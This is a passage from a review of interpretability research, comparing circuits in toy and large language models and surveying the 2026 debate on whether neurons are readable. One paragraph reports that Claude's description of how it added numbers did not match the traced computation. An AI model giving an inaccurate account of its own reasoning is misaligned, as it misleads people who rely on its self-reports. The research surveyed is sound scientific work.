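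Olsson and colleagues' broader claim, which linked induction heads to in-context learning in general, is less secure. Models also use function vectors, which are compact summaries of a task (such as "give the opposite") in the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding a function vector to the model's activations on a new text can make it perform the task there. In the grammar-trained model, function vectors became much more effective around the time the induction heads formed. Rohweder and colleagues did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

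These questions are also harder to test by ablation in large models, because when a researcher removes one component, later ones often compensate (the Hydra effect). Rohweder and colleagues found this effect in both OLMo-1B and the grammar-trained model, where it was stronger.

### Addition by circles or by many small rules

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the rotation algorithm from modular addition in three general language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

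In GPT-J's residual stream, they could describe each number *a* well with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each T gives a circle that takes T steps to go around. Kantamneni and Tegmark call these circles, combined with the steadily growing *a*, a helix. Unlike the toy network's circles, these are connected with decimal digits. For instance, a number's position on the T = 10 circle gives its last digit.

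To add 36 and 59 by rotation, a model would add their positions on each circle:

| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T = 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| T = 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

On the T = 10 circle, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at position 5. All four circles return to the start after 100 steps, so 95 and 195 have the same position on each circle, though the steadily growing part could differ between them.

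Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing the model's activations at that number with the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored all the original activations. The corresponding figures were 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

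They also traced the calculation through the layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers fitted formulas made mostly of waves to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons. When they replaced those inputs with the formulas' values and set all other neurons to their averages, the model did about 75% as well.

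However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other models. On some other tasks, including division and multiplication, the helix did worse than the standard summary, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has more structure than the helix captures.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded instead that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each follow a simple rule. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Some other neurons respond when a number is even. Each rule adds a little to the score of the correct answer, and together they usually give it the highest score.

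For each of the four arithmetic operations, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to do the calculations. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less.

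Pythia-6.9B also seems to have learned arithmetic differently from the toy network, which memorised its examples and then switched to rotation. Pythia's rules built up gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier method. But their analysis began at the first checkpoint where the model was good at arithmetic, so it could not have detected an earlier method that worked poorly.

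The accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule and also picks out one point on the T = 10 circle. It is still unclear whether such neurons together perform a rotation or add up separate evidence for the answer. The list of rules also does not predict mistakes well. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, although their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

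In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition with a mixture of approximate and exact steps. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with transcoder features and traced how the features influenced one another on individual prompts. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One gives an approximate sum, near 92. The other uses a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

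The same table feature is active in text that never mentions addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature is therefore part of a general method for adding last digits that the model uses in different settings.

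When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. The tracing showed no such step, so Claude's description did not help in choosing between the accounts. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present the successes.

### Open brackets in a billion-parameter model

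Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B. They gave the model strings of nested brackets and removed each of its 144 attention heads and MLPs in turn. They also restored components one at a time to a damaged copy, until it had recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. Further tests assigned 26 components to five stages:

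| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Identify each bracket | The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads |
| Update the record of open brackets | The next five MLPs and three early heads |
| Read which type has to close next | Five heads in middle and late layers |
| Convert that type into a closing bracket | One MLP |
| Shape the final prediction | The last three MLPs |

The record resembles the textbook stack. Twenty-four directions in the activations encode which levels of nesting are in use and the type of bracket at each. When the researchers removed these directions from the components that write the record, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

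The two-layer networks that Sharma and colleagues trained found the last open bracket mainly with one attention head. Pythia-1B uses many more components for this task, and some of them duplicate one another. Removing all eight of its first-layer heads together did far more damage than removing each one separately did in total.

The study also shows how probes can mislead. For strings with two bracket types, a probe on the untrained model's activations explained 86% of the variation in nesting depth, although the weights were still random and the model could not have learned to use the depth. In contrast, the variation explained by a probe for the distance to the last open bracket rose from 3% to 68% during training.

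Most of the errors that lowered accuracy to 61.4% were opening brackets, which were usually also allowed at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time. The greater limitation is that Ji and colleagues identified the circuit only on artificial strings, and the model may handle brackets in ordinary prose or computer code differently.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

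Karpathy's *War and Peace* network tracked its position in the line with a cell whose value fell steadily. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. This task is harder because Claude reads tokens of varying length instead of single characters, and has to work out the line width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

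The researchers took passages of prose and broke the lines at a fixed width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. It tracks its position in the line with ten features, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. The average activations for the 150 counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them.

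A single falling value like the LSTM cell's would not work well here, because attention compares two quantities by multiplying them. If the model stored the current count i and the line width k as plain numbers, their product would just grow as either increased. If it stored them as positions on a circle, a head could calculate a score such as:

cos(w(i + d − k))

This score is highest when the line is d characters short of its full width. The toy networks' rotation algorithm scores possible answers with the same kind of formula. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of Claude's heads rotate the count in this way before comparing it with the width. Claude uses several heads with different values of d because one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

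To count characters, five first-layer heads estimate the position in the line from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Second-layer heads refine the estimate. Later, the model combines the number of characters left in the line with the length of the predicted next word.

When the researchers removed the six dimensions, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations with the average for a different count changed whether Claude broke the line.

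Both networks track the position in the line, but they represent it differently. A simple probe that treated the count as a single number would have missed this difference. It could account for 98.5% of the count's variation, which might have seemed to confirm that Claude counts as the LSTM does.

Small transformers would make a fairer comparison than an LSTM. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny language models can predict line breaks, given enough context. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well they do.

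### Choosing the right name

In a task called indirect object identification, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this and found several kinds of attention head that pass information from one to the next.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on this task alone. Each sentence was reduced to three names, such as "John Mary John", and a marker. The correct answer in this example is "Mary". With six possible names, there were only 60 different sequences.

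A single attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Two heads in one layer solved the task perfectly. The first head raised the scores of both names, and the second mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the other's. For example, if the first head adds 1 to each name and the second adds 1 to "Mary" and subtracts 1 from "John", "Mary" ends up with 2 and "John" with 0. Like Shlegeris's four-string example, this is a task that skip-trigrams cannot do but a one-layer transformer can.

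Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit may be more complicated because the model had to learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of tasks. GPT-2 small also has 12 layers and must handle names in real sentences. Every training batch for the tiny model contained all 60 sequences, so it never had to handle an unfamiliar one. A two-layer version with one head per layer learned another solution, in which the second head depended heavily on the first.

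### Are the circuits tidy only because the tasks are?

Such results support a common objection to toy models. A network trained on one simple task can use all its parts for that task, so we may learn little from its circuit about a model that learned thousands of tasks from messy text. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the algorithms found in toy arithmetic networks extend to large, general models.

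The objection is partly right, because training data affects which mechanisms form. The n-gram model, for example, has no induction heads. But toy tasks don't reliably produce tidy circuits. Most of Zhong and colleagues' modular-addition networks had no clear circles, and ARC's 432-parameter network is still unexplained.

Researchers usually defend small models as a source of hypotheses to test on large ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark knew to look for circles and rotations because of the toy networks, and their tests could have failed. But a hypothesis also narrows the search. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to GPT-J's neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types of rule that they had defined themselves, and each team found much of what it was looking for.

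Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem at the start of their work on line breaks. They first trained probes for quantities they expected Claude to track and made little progress, because the model did not represent those quantities cleanly. They got further with features that an unsupervised method had found.

Toy models can also help explain a discovery already made in a large model. Claude's curve has ripples, so some distant counts look more alike than closer ones. The researchers reproduced these ripples by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. This supports the general explanation that ripples arise when many values have to share a few dimensions, and the support doesn't depend on a small network having learned the same task as Claude.

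The choice of task probably matters as much as the size of the model. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that come up naturally in predicting text, and Trott expects mechanisms to carry over best when they are closely tied to sequences of tokens. By both standards, repeating names and closing links in enwik8 are better subjects than addition modulo 113.

### What carried over

| Mechanism | What matches in large models | What differs or remains untested | Verdict |
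|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | The algorithm, the pair of heads and the course of training | How much they contribute to in-context learning in general | Fully, for copying repeated text |
| Addition by rotation | Numbers placed on circles | The rotation step, and the role of approximate sums and simple rules | Partly |
| Bracket matching | A record of open brackets that the model uses | The components, and brackets in natural text | Partly |
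| Counting towards a line break | Tracking the position in the line | A curve built by many heads instead of a single cell | Partly |
| Choosing the right name | The behaviour | A longer chain of heads instead of two that add up | Not the circuit |

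## Whether neurons in large models are as tangled as toy models suggested

An MLP neuron would be a convenient unit for explaining a large language model, because nobody has to train a second network to find it. Most researchers turned away from neurons after Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that a toy network can store more features than it has dimensions. Language involves far more words, names and facts than a layer has neurons, so large models seemed likely to store features in overlapping directions too, with a typical neuron taking part in several unrelated features. Researchers would first have to find those directions. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this step is mostly unnecessary.

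### Sparse autoencoders at scale

Researchers usually find the directions with sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues used one to extract readable features from a one-layer transformer in 2023, and others then applied the method to much larger models. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues later used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. Researchers have also used features to steer models and to compare one model with another.

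However, the features were an imperfect substitute for the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems. An autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, so its explanations include an error term that nobody can interpret. One feature can split into several narrower ones, or stop responding to examples that a narrower feature has taken over. Using autoencoders to follow a model through training takes extra computation. For many purposes, methods trained on labelled examples work better.

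Scoring the features was another problem. There are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have a language model describe each feature and then test the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions. They then gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and had it use the description to predict whether the feature was active on those tokens.

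In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for their one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so a high score is much weaker evidence for a large model than for a small one.

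A random network can pass because its activations still depend on which token it received. A feature that responds only to "the" is easy to describe, whether or not training produced it. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's code with new noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to about chance. Features in the trained models' later layers did respond to a wider range of tokens, while the random models' features stayed tied to one or a few, but the standard score did not measure this difference.

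Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

### The argument that early models misled the field

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons because they misread their early examples. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped find some of those examples while at OpenAI, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common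 to both.

Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would combine the dog neurons' signals to recover the car feature. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

InceptionV1's last layer had looked the most tangled, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that have since become common, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the large ones separate neurons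 responded to particular cars. Under superposition, one would expect a network that is short of neurons to combine unrelated things in one neuron instead.

This part of the argument concerns design more than size, since InceptionV1 became readable without getting larger. The early results for language models did come from much smaller networks. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model, in which the median interpretability score for neurons was 0. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the project's most generous measure.

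Cammarata's recent figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In Qwen and many other recent language models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate g and a second value u, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If u is −2, the activation is −7.9 when g is 4 but only 0.1 when g is −4. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream and a negative one subtracts it, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them the neuron's poles.

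In the audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so even 2% of its poles is roughly 65,000.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

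Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages, which depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. The auditing tool also made mistakes. For example, it reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, but it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next.

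The flexible definition of a job is a weakness of the argument. Someone could connect almost any two things after the fact with a story about gradual growth, so the story needs support from observations made during training or from predictions about new text. Even if the percentages are right, they concern only whether people can label neurons. Reading the circuits that neurons form and understanding the whole network are separate achievements.

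### How well labels fit

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by prediction in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not independent of the essay. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activated it and how later neurons used its output, then grouped its activations into modes by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

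AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them:

| Test of the descriptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether a neuron will be active in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace a removed neuron's strong activations with guesses based on its description | Repairs 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

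The first test is the easiest, because random text rarely mentions Colorado and even a vague description would usually be enough. The second is harder because it requires a guess for each token and measures the effect on the model's predictions. The third shows that the descriptions also work on texts the agents hadn't seen. But the descriptions are most accurate for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values. The researchers also say that some neurons are polysemantic.

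*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides evidence from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the text that activates it, the neuron would appear to have two unrelated functions. An automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name.

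In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against widespread mixing, because a neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron whose output mixed unrelated concepts should often add both together. However, the 1% is a share of sampled cases, and the share of neurons that ever do this could be higher.

*NeuronScope* (January 2026) still describes neurons as mixtures, reporting that many respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, so a single description is too vague. The John neuron shows how both accounts could be right, since a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have one effect. Given the results from random networks, a good score for a neuron's label is stronger evidence if neurons in a randomised copy of the model score much worse.

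The labels are already accurate enough to be useful. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

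Together, these studies support the claim that people can label most neurons in some large models, at least when the neurons are strongly active. They don't yet confirm the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

### Smaller shares but larger numbers

Labels would be less useful if the model's predictions depended on many weak activations. Tigges and colleagues tested this by keeping only the strongest activations and setting the rest to zero. In their mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the strongest 320 of these (7.8%) raised the loss by 2.9%. If a model scored 1 bpc on enwik8, a 2.9% increase would add about 0.36 MB to the compressed file, slightly more than the difference in compressed size between NNCP v3.2 and cmix v21.

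To see whether this holds for other models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. The 23 open models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was much higher:

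| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports Cammarata's claim that small language models were unrepresentative in one respect, because their activity is spread over a larger share of their neurons. The rising number matters more for explaining a prediction in full, because nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 neurons, even if every neuron had a perfect label. However, the method keeps the neurons with the largest activations, which aren't always the ones with the largest effect on the output, so a better selection method might need fewer neurons.

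The 7.8% figure also understates the share of neurons needed in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, because it leaves out a shared expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can also look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons will be strongly active on only a few distinct tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not hold for the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% claim directly.

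### Superposition in the residual stream

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Cammarata's and the standard view. She thinks a typical transformer stores extra features in overlapping directions in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits the claim to models that are well trained and close to full capacity, since a model with plenty of spare room doesn't need to compress anything.

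The part about the residual stream is easier to support, because all the layers share one stream and it has far fewer dimensions than there are things to store. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers write to a stream of 4,096 numbers. Turner and colleagues' interference weights result from passing so many connections through so few dimensions.

Linsefors gives several reasons to expect something different in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, and she doubts that using part of the network to correct the errors would be worthwhile. Toy networks such as Newgas's show that computing in superposition is possible, but the 50-neuron network computed all 100 of its functions only when researchers penalised large errors unusually heavily.

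Linsefors also points to the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which found fewer MLP parts in use than there are MLP neurons. Their four-layer model has 12,288 MLP neurons, and the decomposition used 9,972 parts for the attention and MLP matrices combined. If the neurons computed many more things than there are neurons, we would expect more parts. But this evidence comes from one small model, and the parts don't fully reproduce its performance, which could be because the method missed some computations.

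The results on labels fit her view but don't settle the question. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Ruling out superposition in an MLP layer would require counting all the features the layer computes and comparing the total with the number of neurons, and there is no agreed way to do that.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes the opposite view, that each neuron contributes to several features at once. Its model was still improving when training stopped, so it may not meet Linsefors's condition of being well trained. For large models, her position fits the evidence better than the view that neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it is still a conjecture.

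A model without superposition in its neurons would still need a way to store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that neurons with clear meanings could store many facts in combination, much as a few thousand words can express far more than a few thousand statements.

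### Reading circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and Stanford University tested whether neurons can serve as the parts of a circuit. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". Using 300 pairs of these openings, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit, set every other neuron to its average value, and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They calculated its score like the fraction of loss recovered, but used the strength of the preference instead of the loss, with the model with every neuron averaged as the baseline.

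A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1. When the researchers did the reverse and averaged only those 200, the model lost nearly all of its preference. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers measured the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Each number in that output is a sum over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this sum, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders.

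The circuit of 200 neurons is consistent with Gemma needing 286,000 for a token. The 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's predictions on general text, whereas the circuit only has to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb. Averaging the other neurons over similar sentences also keeps whatever information those sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. The circuit also contains no attention heads, which continue to run as usual.

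Arora and colleagues also repeated a study that Lindsey and colleagues had done with transcoders, in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This supports the claim that researchers can find and partly read circuits for chosen tasks, sometimes without a second network.

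Labeling neurons doesn't make all the connections between them readable. In Qwen3-32B, more than a trillion pairs of neurons could interact through the residual stream, and even a large connection may be only interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe only 0.4% of the individual weights they tested in Pythia-70m. Their test was different and their model much smaller, but the result suggests that single connections may be much harder to explain than neurons.

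Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a problem for reading directions as concepts, whether they come from neurons or autoencoders. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A neuron also adds the same vector at different strengths, so later layers might treat weak and strong activations as different signals. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so his results show that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not how often it does so with its own activations.

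### What the labels leave out

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly objected to its inference that a network with readable neurons can be understood. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda also disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

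Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A list of what every neuron responds to does not explain how the neurons work together. ARC's 432-parameter network shows how much such a list can leave out. Even approximate formulas for some of its neurons, which give more information than labels, were not enough to estimate the network's accuracy.

A reply by testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions whether even the labels would hold in the situations that matter most for safety. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so a label that works on ordinary text may not be enough. The reply suggests testing the labels on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, strange tokens that cause models to malfunction, and new patterns the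 model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

None of the 2026 studies reconstructs a large model's predictions from its neuron labels. Tigges and colleagues came closest by replacing a neuron's activations with guesses based on its description, but they scored the replacements one neuron at a time. Replacing all the neurons this way could let small errors build up from layer to layer, as they did in the proofs for the crosscoder. So even if most of a large network's neurons turn out to have clear labels, there is no direct evidence that researchers understand the whole network.
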